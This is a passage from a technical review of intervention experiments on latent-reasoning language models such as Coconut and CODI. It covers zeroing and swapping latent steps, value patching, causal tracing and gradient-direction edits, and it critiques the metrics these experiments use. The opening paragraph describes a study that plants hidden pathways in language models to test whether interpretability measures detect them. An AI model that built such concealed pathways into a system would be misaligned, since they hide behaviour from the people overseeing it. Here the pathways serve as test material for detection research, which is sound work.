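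Distance from natural vectors may not show which case applies. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four ordinary language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts and could activate only when an intervention pushed the network out of its usual range. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural vector was worse than chance at identifying which successful interventions worked through a planted pathway. It scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The interventions that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than the others. However, in GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units, so the problem may be rare there.

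### Zeroing one step at a time

Li and colleagues replaced one latent step at a time with zeros in the same Coconut and CODI models that they had stopped early. The flip rate, the share of answers that changed, was about 0.1 to 0.2 or higher for several models on GSM8K and mostly below 0.1 on CommonsenseQA.

The effect of zeroing a step also depended on which step it was. In several models, the flip rate peaked at a middle step. Coconut models generally had higher flip rates than CODI models with the same base model, especially on GSM8K. Stronger base models had lower flip rates with both methods, although some steps still mattered more than others.

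Li and colleagues conclude that arithmetic problems rely more on intermediate latent computation than commonsense questions do. The difference in flip rates fits this conclusion, although some of the difference may come from GSM8K's open-ended answers.

To check whether zeros were a special case, they compared them with five alternatives on CODI with Llama 1B: the average over all steps, the average at the step being replaced, and noise added to the original vector or to either average. The same steps stood out each time, but weaker perturbations lowered the flip rates overall. This supports their finding that some steps matter more than others, but not any particular flip rate. They preferred zeros partly on the grounds that the strength of the intervention would not depend on the typical size of a model's hidden states, but zeroing moves a vector by exactly its own length, so the change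 is bigger in a model with longer vectors. They acknowledge that zeroing may push the model outside its natural range.

An arithmetic model can also depend on all its steps together much more than single-step rates suggest. When Jin and colleagues replaced every latent step of a fully trained GPT-2 Coconut model with those from another GSM8K question, 93.23% of its answers changed.

### Swapping steps between questions on MMLU

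Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of swap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge with four options per question. They gave four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters another question's written reasoning in one condition and another question's latent steps in the other.

| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before → after | Answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before → after | Answers changed |
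|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

With written reasoning, accuracy fell sharply, and in two models it fell to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. With Coconut, it changed by at most 3.4 points. The identical 75.2% for LLaMA 2 and Qwen may be an error, since LLaMA 2 is a much weaker model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent steps act as placeholders that influence the answer weakly, if at all.

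Latent steps with a "weak" effect can still influence answers. In the last column, foreign latent steps changed almost a quarter of Falcon's answers, even though its accuracy fell by only 3.4 points. Most of the changes must therefore have been corrections and new errors that offset each other, or wrong answers that changed into other wrong answers.

A more serious objection is that these models had never learned to use latent steps on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues had trained them for six passes over PrOntoQA, the true-or-false puzzles about invented categories, with five latent steps. Nothing in this training rewarded putting a fact about chemistry or law into a latent vector. PrOntoQA is also poor training for relying on latent steps, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that models almost always give the same answer to its puzzles without any. The models with written reasoning had the same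 extra training, but as chat models they had already practiced reading text and continuing from it.

The comparison with written reasoning has another weakness. If a borrowed explanation ends by choosing option B, a model can copy that choice, and its accuracy will fall to about chance. This drop would show that the text strongly influences the answer, but not that the model needed its own reasoning to answer correctly.

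The swaps therefore show that latent steps learned on logic puzzles have little effect on a model's answers to knowledge questions. They don't establish the broader claim that Coconut's steps are placeholders in general, and the 93.23% flip rate on GSM8K is strong evidence against it. A fairer test would repeat the swap on a Coconut model trained on MMLU, like the one Zhang and colleagues built for a separate experiment.

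### When the replacement decides the result

The choice of replacement made an especially large difference in Jin and colleagues' CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced all six latent steps on ProsQA in three ways and measured the flip rate at the end of training:

| Replacement | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 36.91% |
| Average vector at each position | 0.39% |
| Noise of matching length | 1.40% |

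An experimenter who replaced the latent steps only with zeros would conclude that they strongly affect the answers, since random guessing between the two options would change about 50% of answers. Replacing the steps with averages changed only about one answer in 256.

Zeros probably cause a malfunction rather than remove information the model was using, so the results for averages and noise are better evidence about what the model needs. The averages contain nothing specific to the question, and the noise contains almost nothing of the original vector, yet nearly every answer stayed the same. Aswal and colleagues also found that their Llama-based CODI model lost no accuracy on ProsQA when they removed its latent steps.

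Zeroing a vector changed 26 times as many answers as replacing it with noise of the same length, and the size of the change can't explain this difference. Zeroing moves the vector by its own length, while replacing it with noise, which is nearly at right angles to it, moves it about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ times as far.

One possible cause is that Llama models rescale each vector to a standard size before processing it, though Jin and colleagues did not test this. Rescaling brings noise to the usual size but leaves a vector of zeros unchanged, which gives the first layer an input unlike any from training.

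Replacing latent steps with zeros also gave a misleading result in an image-reasoning model. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves et al., 2026) tested Monet after supervised training but before reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on questions about details in pictures was normally 76%. This fell to 41% with zeros and 71% with noise, but was 75% with latent steps made from part of an unrelated image and 78% when the model skipped its latent steps.

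Viveiros and colleagues argue that if even one replacement leaves accuracy unchanged, and that replacement contains no information about the answer, then the model doesn't need its latent steps to reach that accuracy. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because it could come from lost information or from a malfunction. Trying several replacements raises the chance that one looks harmless by luck, so they ran significance tests on three benchmarks. No model did significantly better with its own latent steps than with every replacement. As with removal, unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out that the latent steps influence the model's answers.

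The same reasoning helps with a much more violent test by Cui and colleagues. After the latent phase, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension to the latent embedding. The typical length of such noise is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of dimensions, so it can be compared with the average length of the vectors:

$$\text{GPT-2: } \frac{100\sqrt{768}}{24.42} \approx \frac{2771}{24.42} \approx 113, \qquad \text{Llama: } \frac{100\sqrt{2048}}{44.08} \approx \frac{4525}{44.08} \approx 103$$

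The noise was thus more than a hundred times as long as the vectors it corrupted. For written reasoning, Cui and colleagues added the noise to the last token before the answer. They also tested two methods that supervise the latent steps more closely. SIM-CoT trains each step so that a decoder can recover the matching written step from it, and CoLaR trains the steps to match compressed versions of the written tokens.

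| Method | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 36.97% → 20.61% | 99.40% → 99.40% | 34.09% → 3.79% | 97.80% → 89.00% |
| CODI | 55.57% → 27.45% | 100.00% → 99.60% | 43.59% → 8.87% | 80.80% → 80.80% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.03% → 10.08% | 100.00% → 97.60% | 42.23% → 7.05% | 80.60% → 75.60% |
| CoLaR | 25.23% → 3.32% | 98.20% → 60.92% | 18.44% → 2.84% | 77.52% → 46.80% |
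| Written reasoning | 61.74% → 0.03% | 90.60% → 0.40% | 43.56% → 0.08% | 81.00% → 0.00% |

The informative results are those where the model kept some or all of its accuracy despite the noise. Noise did not lower the accuracy of Coconut on Llama on ProsQA, so its answers there can't depend on the contents of the vector that the noise destroyed. On GSM8K it still scored 20.61% with noise, which Cui and colleagues take as a sign that the model gets many answers by a shortcut.

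The large drops are harder to interpret. With written reasoning, accuracy on ProsQA fell to 0.40% and 0.00%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. The models had evidently stopped giving usable answers, so these drops can't show how much they relied on the reasoning. Some of the latent models' losses may also be damage of this kind. GPT-2 Coconut lost 8.8 points on ProsQA, but when Jin and colleagues used noise of matching length on their own fully trained GPT-2 Coconut model, none of its answers changed.

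### Changing a vector too late

A coding error can make latent steps look irrelevant even with a well-chosen replacement. At each position, every layer computes two vectors, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later positions attend to that position, and the value is the information they receive from it. As *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) explains, models store these keys and values in a cache so that they don't have to recompute the whole sequence for each new token.

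When a latent reasoning model takes a step, it runs the vector $c_t$ through all its layers and stores the resulting keys and values. Later positions use only these keys and values, so overwriting $c_t$ afterwards has no effect on the rest of the computation. The flip rate is then zero, and the experimenter may conclude that the latent steps don't affect the answer. Jin and colleagues avoid this by replacing $c_t$ before the model feeds it back in.

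An edit can also come too late to change some of the information available to later tokens. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes an edit to an ordinary language model made after the attention operation in layer 29. The edit could change the stored keys and values only in layers 30 to 35. Those in layers 0 to 29 came from the original run, so later tokens could still attend to unedited information there.

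In CODI, changing the cache alone can change the answer. *SCIT* (2026) reports replacing only the cached keys and values of a GPT-2 CODI model's latent steps to induce a particular new answer. The new answer won in 70.4% of cases at the fifth step and in every case at the sixth. In a blog post, *Latent Reasoning Sprint #3*, adding a direction to the cache steered a CODI model, but adding one to the hidden state did not. Editing the hidden state after the cache was complete would produce this pattern.

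A common safeguard is to replace each latent vector with an exact copy of itself and confirm that the output stays the same. This check, which Jin and colleagues used, rules out accidental changes elsewhere in the program. It can't detect an edit made too late to affect the output, because the output would stay the same then too. To detect that error, an experimenter can check that substituting a different vector changes the stored keys and values, or run the same code on a task where the replacement should harm performance.

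Cui and colleagues' results include a check of the second kind. They added their noise after the latent phase had ended, which could have been too late to affect the answer, but the same procedure cut GPT-2 Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.09% to 3.79%, so the noise was clearly reaching the answer. This makes the stable ProsQA scores more credible. However, the noise may not have reached every latent step. They describe adding it to the embedding of the latent token, and if that means only the last latent token, the model could still use the cached results of the earlier steps.

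## Patching content from one problem into another

The flip rate can't show whether a replaced latent step held a number the model needed or the replacement only disrupted the model's computation. A better test is to work out in advance which answer the replacement should produce. If the model gives exactly that answer, it probably used the content of the replacement, because disruption alone would rarely lead to the same number.

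### Predicting the new answer

A team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more. Then each current member recruits 2 people, and the question is how many people are on the team now. The first intermediate value is 3 + 5 = 8, the second is 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24.

Suppose one latent step holds the 16, and an experimenter overwrites it with the matching step from a problem whose second value is 20. If the model adds the value in that step to the 8, it will answer 28.

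The problem that supplies the step, called the donor, has its own answer. For example, a team of 4 might recruit 6, and each member might then recruit 2, which gives 10, then 20, and a final answer of 30. The possible results therefore mean different things:

| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 24 | The model ignored the patched step or got the 16 from somewhere else |
| 28 | The model took the 20 from the patched step and the 8 from its own problem |
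| 30 | The patched step also carried the donor's first value or its final answer |
| Any other number | The patch disrupted the model |

A flip rate does not distinguish between the last three rows. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, treats this distinction as the key test of a patch. It compares the patched output with the predicted new result and, where appropriate, with the original result.

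Patching in a random vector and counting how often the model still answers 28 gives an estimate of how often it gives that answer by accident. This is better than assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly, because real errors aren't. If they were spread evenly over 50 numbers, the model would answer 28 only 2% of the time, and a rate of 20% would be hard to explain as accidental.

Much of this advantage disappears on questions with two options, such as those in ProsQA, because a model that guesses after a patch will give the predicted answer about half the time.

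### Moving a single value

The early three-mode CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B has been the main subject of this test. Its makers wrote 20 problem templates like the one about the team, each with two intermediate values, and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. When they decoded the latent vectors, the first value appeared at the third vector and the second value at the fifth. To find out whether the model used these values, they overwrote one vector at a time in three ways:

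- **Same values.** The replacement was an average over other problems with the same intermediate values.
- **Different values.** The replacement was an average over problems with different intermediate values.
- **Random.** The replacement was a random vector.

The different-value average clearly lowered accuracy at the third and fifth vectors, while the same-value average left it unchanged. Neither average changed accuracy at the other positions.

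The same-value patch serves as a control because it also puts an averaged vector from other problems into the model. If the model couldn't handle such vectors, this patch should have lowered accuracy too, so the loss of accuracy must come mainly from the wrong values.

Random vectors in the last two positions did no harm either. The model seems to need no more latent steps once the second value is in place. This fits the finding that it was most accurate when it stopped after five steps, although it had always taken six in training.

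The experimenters then tried to steer the answer by overwriting only the fifth vector with an average for a chosen second value. They counted how often the model gave the answer predicted from that value. The model almost never gave that answer without a patch, and it gave it much more often with this patch than with no patch or a random vector.

This worked whether the average came from the same template or from other templates. Other templates use different stories, so the fifth vector seems to store the number in a form that the model can use in more than one kind of problem.

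Still, the predicted answer didn't appear very often. The patch changed only one vector, and the model could work out 16 again from the 3, the 5 and the 2 in the question. The experimenters had also found that the model computes part of the intermediate results, and even part of the final answer, while reading the question. The test therefore shows that the value in the fifth vector influences the answer, but not that the model depends on this copy of it.

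### A smaller model that usually gives the predicted answer

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, got a much stronger effect from a tiny CODI model with three layers. They trained it only on arithmetic modulo 50, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 49. The model reads three numbers and has to calculate:

$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1 \pmod{50}, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

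For the inputs 3, 5 and 2, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 16 and the answer $s_3$ is 33. For 4, 6 and 2, $s_2$ is 25 and the answer is 51, which wraps round to 1. The last input is 2 in both problems, so if the model works on the first problem but receives $s_2$ from the second, it should answer 1.

Liang and Pan built many pairs like this and copied the hidden state from one problem into the other, one position at a time.

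| Position of the swap | Any change of answer | Change to the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that starts the latent phase | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Latent step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Latent step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% |

The gap between the columns at step 2 is the 19.5% of answers that changed to something other than the predicted number. These changes look like disruption, but a plain flip rate would not distinguish them from the 71.5% that matched the prediction. Chance can't explain the 71.5%, since a wrong answer picked at random from the other 49 numbers would match the prediction about 2% of the time.

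Swaps at later steps had less effect. At step 5 only 0.5% of answers changed to the predicted one, and at step 6 none did. The model could still read the original value from the earlier positions, which the swap had not changed, so these results don't show that the later steps are empty.

The design's weakness is that the swapped state could have carried the donor's final answer instead of $s_2$. The paired problems share their last number, so the predicted answer is the same as the donor's. A second experiment makes this explanation unlikely. Liang and Pan corrupted a single input by doubling it, then copied hidden states from the uncorrupted run into the corrupted one.

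When $x_2$ was corrupted, patching the first latent step restored about 80% of the answers. When $x_3$ was corrupted, patching the latent steps restored none, but patching the position just before the answer restored all of them. The latent steps evidently carried $s_2$ and not the finished answer, because patching in the finished answer should have repaired both kinds of damage. The last number evidently took the direct path, much as in the invented Relay model.

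### Taking the numbers out of the question

Patching can also test whether latent steps are enough to produce the correct answer when they don't carry the question's numbers. In the Llama-based model, the experimenters made 50 versions of each template with different numbers and averaged the hidden states over them. Averaging preserved the structure of the problem but removed the particular numbers. The model almost never answered correctly with these averaged states patched in.

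They then patched in latent steps from intact problems:

| Latent steps patched in | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The problem's own steps | about 20% |
| Average over other problems with the same values | about 20% |
| Average over other problems with different values | no recovery |

The model's normal accuracy on these problems was 55%. Liang and Pan express results like this as a *lift*, the share of the lost accuracy that a patch restores:

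$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{damaged}}{\text{clean} - \text{damaged}} \approx \frac{20 - 0}{55 - 0} \approx 36\%$$

The averaged steps in the second row come from other problems and have little in common with the original except its two intermediate values, yet they restored as much accuracy as the problem's own steps. The values seem to account for nearly everything that the steps contributed. In the team problem, once the model has 8, 16 and the problem's structure, all that remains is to add the two numbers.

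Nearly two thirds of the lost accuracy did not come back. The model may usually need the question's numbers as well, or the averaged states, which no real question produces, may have interfered with the last calculation.

This test is also easier to pass than steering the answer because, as with the invented Quiet steps model, a blanked-out question can't lead the model to a different answer. When the experimenters patched the fifth vector, the question was intact and could still lead the model to its original answer.

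All these problems came from fixed templates with exactly two intermediate values, so it was easy to know where to look and what to predict. For most GSM8K questions, an experimenter would first have to find out which value the model stores at which step.

### Steps that store and steps that compute

An independent study, *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025), found a similar division of labour in a CODI model based on GPT-2. It describes a cycle in which even-numbered latent steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps operate on them. Two results support this. Interfering with the parts of a vector that represent numbers did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the experimenters forced the model to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the computation steps.

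A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than patching that produces a predicted new answer. But merely disrupting the model wouldn't explain why accuracy falls most at every second step.

The Llama-based model holds its values at the third and fifth of seven vectors. The first vector is produced at the marker that starts the latent phase, before the six trained steps. If that vector is number zero, the values are at steps 2 and 4, which resolves the apparent conflict in numbering. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1 Tuned Lens and Logit Lens on CODI*, a blog post, also finds intermediate answers mainly at the steps it numbers 2 and 4, and connects them to the storage steps in *Scratchpad Thinking*.

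So two CODI models with different base networks appear to have learned a similar routine for arithmetic, though the routine may not extend far beyond arithmetic. In *neverix's shortform*, neverix saw the same alternation but thought one part of it, how attention picks out the numbers to combine, must be specific to simple arithmetic.

### Causal tracing

Value patching needs a problem whose intermediate values the experimenter knows. Causal tracing doesn't, so it also works on graph questions. It measures how much of a model's original behaviour returns when an experimenter copies hidden states from one question into a run on another. Aswal and colleagues adapted it to latent steps with three runs:

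1. In the clean run, the model answers the original question.
2. In the corrupted run, it answers a partner question with a different answer.
3. In the patched run, it answers the partner question again, but with the hidden state at one or more positions copied from the clean run.

They compared the output probabilities of the second and third runs with those of the first, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under the first. They averaged it over the words of the answer, leaving out fixed phrases such as "The answer is". The *indirect effect* of patching a site $s$, a particular layer and position, is then:

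$$\text{IE}(s) = 1 - \frac{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean output, and 0 means it restored nothing. A negative value means the patch moved the output further from the clean output.

For the GPT-2 version of Coconut on arithmetic, the average divergence was 10.157 in the corrupted run and 3.165 after Aswal and colleagues patched all the latent steps together. For CODI the two figures were 10.542 and 5.449:

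$$\text{Coconut: } 1 - \frac{3.165}{10.157} \approx 0.69, \qquad \text{CODI: } 1 - \frac{5.449}{10.542} \approx 0.48$$

Patching one step at a time recovered much less, at most 0.40 in Coconut and 0.23 in CODI.

On ProsQA, patching the latent steps had almost no effect. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, patching all of them gave an indirect effect of 0.07, compared with 0.90 for patching the whole question. This agrees with the removal tests on ProsQA.

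The measure is rather strict on graph questions, though, because the clean answer names a category and the partner question may be about other categories. Latent steps that only favoured the first or second option could not bring the original name back, so the measure would miss their effect. Aswal and colleagues also found a small effect on ProsQA when they patched only the attention output, so the influence on that task may not be exactly zero.

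The arithmetic results vary more between models. The values below follow from the average divergences that Aswal and colleagues report.

| Model, arithmetic | Whole question patched | All latent steps patched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2, mixed stages | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, pause tokens | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Llama, Coconut | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Llama, mixed stages | 0.31 | 0.14 |
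| Llama, CODI | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Llama, pause tokens | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Aswal and colleagues write that patching all the latent steps gives the strongest recovery on arithmetic for Coconut, the mixed-stages model and CODI. In the GPT-2 versions, this is true of Coconut and the mixed-stages model, but for CODI, patching the whole question recovers more than patching the latent steps (0.60 against 0.48). They may be describing the pattern across all layers, while these averages probably come from the best layer for each site. In the Llama versions, patching the question recovers more than patching the latent steps in every model.

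The pause-token models pass no results from one step to the next, yet patching their extra positions recovered 0.43 in GPT-2, close to CODI's 0.48. In the Llama versions, patching recovered more for the pause-token models than for CODI.

This is possible because causal tracing copies the hidden states inside the layers, which include whatever the model has computed at each latent position by attending to the question. A high indirect effect therefore shows that the answer depends on computation at the latent positions, but not that the vectors fed back from step to step are responsible.

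An indirect effect of 0.69 also doesn't mean that 69% of the answers returned. Suppose a model is certain of a one-word answer in the clean run. The divergence is then $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of that word in the other run. A divergence of 10.157 corresponds to a probability of about 0.004%, and 3.165 to about 4%, so the patch would have made the clean answer roughly a thousand times more likely but still unlikely. The real averages probably mix questions that recovered completely with others that hardly recovered.

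### Transplanting a whole sequence

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) draw a much bolder conclusion from patching. They compared several interventions on Coconut and CODI models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including transplanting all the latent steps from one problem into another.

| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer | Directional share |
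|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent steps | 10.7% | −0.15 | – |
| Keep only the first step | 8.7% | −0.12 | – |
| Rotate an early step towards an answer | 21.5% | +0.85 | – |
| Gradient edit of an early step | 24.1% | +1.02 | – |
| Transplant all latent steps | 2.5% | −0.05 | 48.3% |
| Transplant written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 | 30.0% |

The gradient edit moves a latent vector a short distance in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. For the second latent vector $z_2$, with $\mathcal{L}$ as the error on that answer, the edit is essentially:

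$$z_2' = z_2 - \eta\,\lVert z_2 \rVert\, \frac{\nabla_{z_2}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_{z_2}\mathcal{L} \rVert}$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, the vector moves by a fifth of its own length.

Chang and colleagues conclude that latent steps encode reasoning plans that transfer from one problem to another. Their main evidence is the last column, where the figure is 48.3% for transplanted latent steps and 30.0% for transplanted text. They take this to show that transplanted latent steps push the model towards the donor's answer, and do so better than transplanted text.

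The paper doesn't define this percentage, and neither obvious definition supports its conclusion very well. It could be the share of *changed* answers that became the donor's answer. In that case, the latent transplant produced the donor's answer on 2.5% × 48.3% ≈ 1.2% of all questions, and the written transplant on 95.0% × 30.0% = 28.5%. The written transplant would then be more than twenty times as effective at transferring an answer.

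The 48.3% could also be the share of *all* questions on which the donor's answer became more likely. That would be close to the 50% expected if the transplant raised or lowered the answer's probability at random.

A simpler reading of the table is that most of these answers don't depend on what the latent steps contain. The model gave the same answer 89.3% of the time with no latent steps and 97.5% with steps from another problem. Replacing the steps changed fewer answers than removing them, so many of the changes in the removal test probably came from losing the familiar format or the room for extra computation, rather than information about the problem.

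This result is very different from that of Jin and colleagues, who found that patching in another question's steps changed nearly all of a GPT-2 Coconut model's answers on GSM8K. Chang and colleagues don't say which of their models the table describes, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Model size may be part of the reason, since Li and colleagues found lower flip rates with stronger base models. A coding error that applied the transplant too late would also produce a rate near zero, although the edits to single steps clearly affected the answer.

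Those edits are the best evidence in the table that the latent steps have any influence. But a gradient edit searches for the change to the vector that moves the output most, and it may find a direction that the model never uses in a normal run. It shows that a latent step *can* change the answer, but not that the step normally helps determine it.

When Chang and colleagues used gradient edits to improve accuracy on GSM8K, scores rose by only 0.4 to 1.8 points across their models. If the edits in the table were similarly strong, most of the 24.1% of answers that changed can't have gone from wrong to right.

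## Locating influence across steps and within a step

Replacing or patching latent steps shows how much they affect the final answer. It doesn't show whether the effect passes through later steps, or which part of each step's vector of 768 or 2,048 numbers is responsible.

### Measuring the influence of one step on another

Li and colleagues measured influence between steps by combining two of their earlier tests. They set step $t$ to zero, let the model recompute the steps after it, and made it stop early and answer right after a later step $s$. They then compared its output probabilities with those from a run that also stopped at $s$ but left step $t$ unchanged.

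In both runs they fed the model the correct answer token by token and recorded the probabilities it gave for each next token. This technique, called teacher forcing, keeps the runs comparable because the model always predicts the same token in both. If $p$ is the normal distribution over possible next tokens $a$, and $q$ is the distribution after the intervention, the KL divergence between them is:

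$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

For example, suppose the model normally gives "19" a probability of 0.8 and "34" the other 0.2, and zeroing a step changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is $0.8 \ln 2 + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.33$. The average over the tokens of the answer, and then over all questions, is the influence $W_{t,s}$. An invented influence matrix for a model with three latent steps could look like this:

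| Step set to zero | Answer read after step 2 | Answer read after step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | – | 0.4 |

Influence between neighbouring steps makes up half of the total here (0.1 + 0.4 out of 1.0). Li and colleagues call this share *locality*. They also calculate the *span*, which is the average distance between two steps, weighted by the influence of one on the other. In the example, the span is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 steps.

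They made the same measurements on models with written reasoning, after splitting the text into at most six steps. On GSM8K, influence ran mainly from each step to the next, with a locality of at least 0.6 for every base model. If influence were equally strong between all 15 pairs of steps, locality would be 5/15 ≈ 0.33. Coconut and CODI had markedly lower locality than written reasoning, and more of their influence reached steps five and six. In Coconut, the strongest links often ran directly from an early step to the last one. CODI had fewer of these long links and varied more between base models.

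The published graphs make the pattern look sharper than it is. They omit links weaker than a tenth of the strongest one, then keep only the strongest outgoing link from each step, so they show at most five of the 15 links. In the invented matrix, step one would have a single arrow, to step three, and the graph would look the same if step one's influence on step two rose from 0.1 to 0.49. Locality and span are better evidence because they use the full matrix.

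A large $W_{1,3}$ doesn't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that information can jump across steps, because zeroing step one also changes step two, which can pass the change on to step three. If the model can't yet give a sensible answer after two steps, the change may barely show until step three, even though it passed through step two. An experimenter could test whether information skips step two by zeroing step one while holding step two at its original value. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because Li and colleagues represented each written step, which contains several tokens, by the hidden state at its last token. An intervention there leaves the step's earlier tokens intact.

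Blocking attention tests the routes more directly. In their tiny CODI model for modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from attending to the six latent steps and the markers on either side of them. Accuracy fell to 3.8%. When they then unblocked one position at a time, unblocking any one of the first four latent steps restored most of the accuracy. The answer position can therefore read the intermediate value from an early step without relying on steps five and six to pass it on. The model also seems to keep several copies of the value, which would help explain why zeroing a single step often changes few answers.

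Chang and colleagues go further and describe early latent steps as "causal hubs". Part of their evidence is that fewer answers change as they keep more of the initial steps. This would happen whichever steps mattered, since keeping all of them leaves the model unchanged. Keeping only the first step reduced the number of changed answers by a fifth, which doesn't suggest that the first step is especially important.

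### Finding the sensitive part of a vector

Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions within each latent vector that matter most to the answer. They used the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction in which a small change to the vector would increase the model's error fastest. At each step, they computed one gradient per question and stacked the gradients as the rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the gradients' total squared length each accounts for. They kept enough of the top directions to account for 95% of that total, and they call the space these directions span the *gradient subspace*.

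They then split each latent vector $h$ into the part inside this subspace, $h^B$, and the rest, $h^\perp$, and changed the strength of the first part:

$$h' = h^\perp + \alpha h^B$$

Here $\alpha = 1$ leaves the vector unchanged, $\alpha = 0$ erases the sensitive part, and larger values amplify it, up to 100 times. For example, suppose the vector is (10, 0.3) and only the second number affects the loss. Erasing the sensitive part gives (10, 0), almost the same vector, while amplifying it 100 times gives (10, 30), which points in a very different direction. As a control, Aswal and colleagues scaled an equal number of random directions in the same way.

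On ProsQA, erasing the sensitive directions changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points in any model. On arithmetic, it usually did much more damage than erasing random ones:

| GSM8K accuracy | Unchanged | Sensitive directions erased | Random directions erased | All latent steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 25.6% |
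| Llama, Coconut | 33.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 12.1% |
| Llama, CODI | 44.4% | 11.3% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

In GPT-2 Coconut, the sensitive part covers about 127 of 768 dimensions, and erasing it did nearly as much damage as removing the steps. In the Llama version of CODI, erasing it did more damage than removing the steps, so a latent step without its key content can apparently disrupt a model more than a missing step does.

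The Llama version of Coconut lost only 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but removing its steps lowered its score by 21 points. The model may depend more on the extra positions or the familiar format than on what the vectors contain, or it may depend on content that this method misses.

Aswal and colleagues also take the small number of sensitive directions as a sign that influence is concentrated in a small part of the vector. On ProsQA, the number may instead be small because few answers are wrong or uncertain. A question that the model answers correctly with near certainty has almost no gradient, so a few wrong or uncertain answers can determine which directions count as sensitive. Consistent with this, models with more wrong answers have more sensitive directions. The Llama models get one or two of the 500 test questions wrong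 and have one or two sensitive directions per step. GPT-2 Coconut gets 10 wrong and has about 12 directions, and GPT-2 CODI gets 100 wrong and has about 33.

### Whether amplification reflects normal use

The next table gives the share of answers that changed when Aswal and colleagues amplified each kind of direction by a factor of 100 in the GPT-2 models.

| GPT-2 model | ProsQA, sensitive | ProsQA, random | GSM8K, sensitive | GSM8K, random |
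|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.4% | 1.2% | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| CODI | 1.2% | 0.9% | 40.0% | 94.4% |
| Pause tokens | 49.4% | 1.1% | 57.4% | 48.1% |

Coconut's sensitive directions can thus change its answers on ProsQA, even though erasing them has no effect. The size of the edit doesn't explain the gap between sensitive and random directions. The part of the vector along the sensitive directions has only 2.6% of the vector's length, so amplifying it by a factor of 100 makes it 2.6 times as long as the original vector. The part along twelve random directions would typically have about $\sqrt{12/768} \approx 12.5\%$ of the length, so the random edit was probably several times larger.

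The result doesn't extend to CODI, whose ProsQA answers hardly changed at any strength. It also isn't specific to latent reasoning, since even more answers changed in the pause-token model, which feeds no vectors back.

Aswal and colleagues report that, on arithmetic, amplifying sensitive or random directions changes answers at comparable rates. This holds for GPT-2 Coconut, but in CODI random directions changed more than twice as many answers as sensitive ones. This may be because the rest of the vector has little effect once one part is strongly amplified. If CODI's sensitive part contains most of the numbers needed, the model could still give many of its original answers from that part alone. At only twice the normal strength, sensitive directions changed more of CODI's answers than random ones did (24.6% versus 10.7%).

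The strongest edits probably reveal little about normal use on arithmetic. Scaled up 100 times, the sensitive part of a GPT-2 Coconut vector is about 37 times as long as the whole original vector. Almost any edit that large could wreck the computation, which would explain why random directions change just as many answers.

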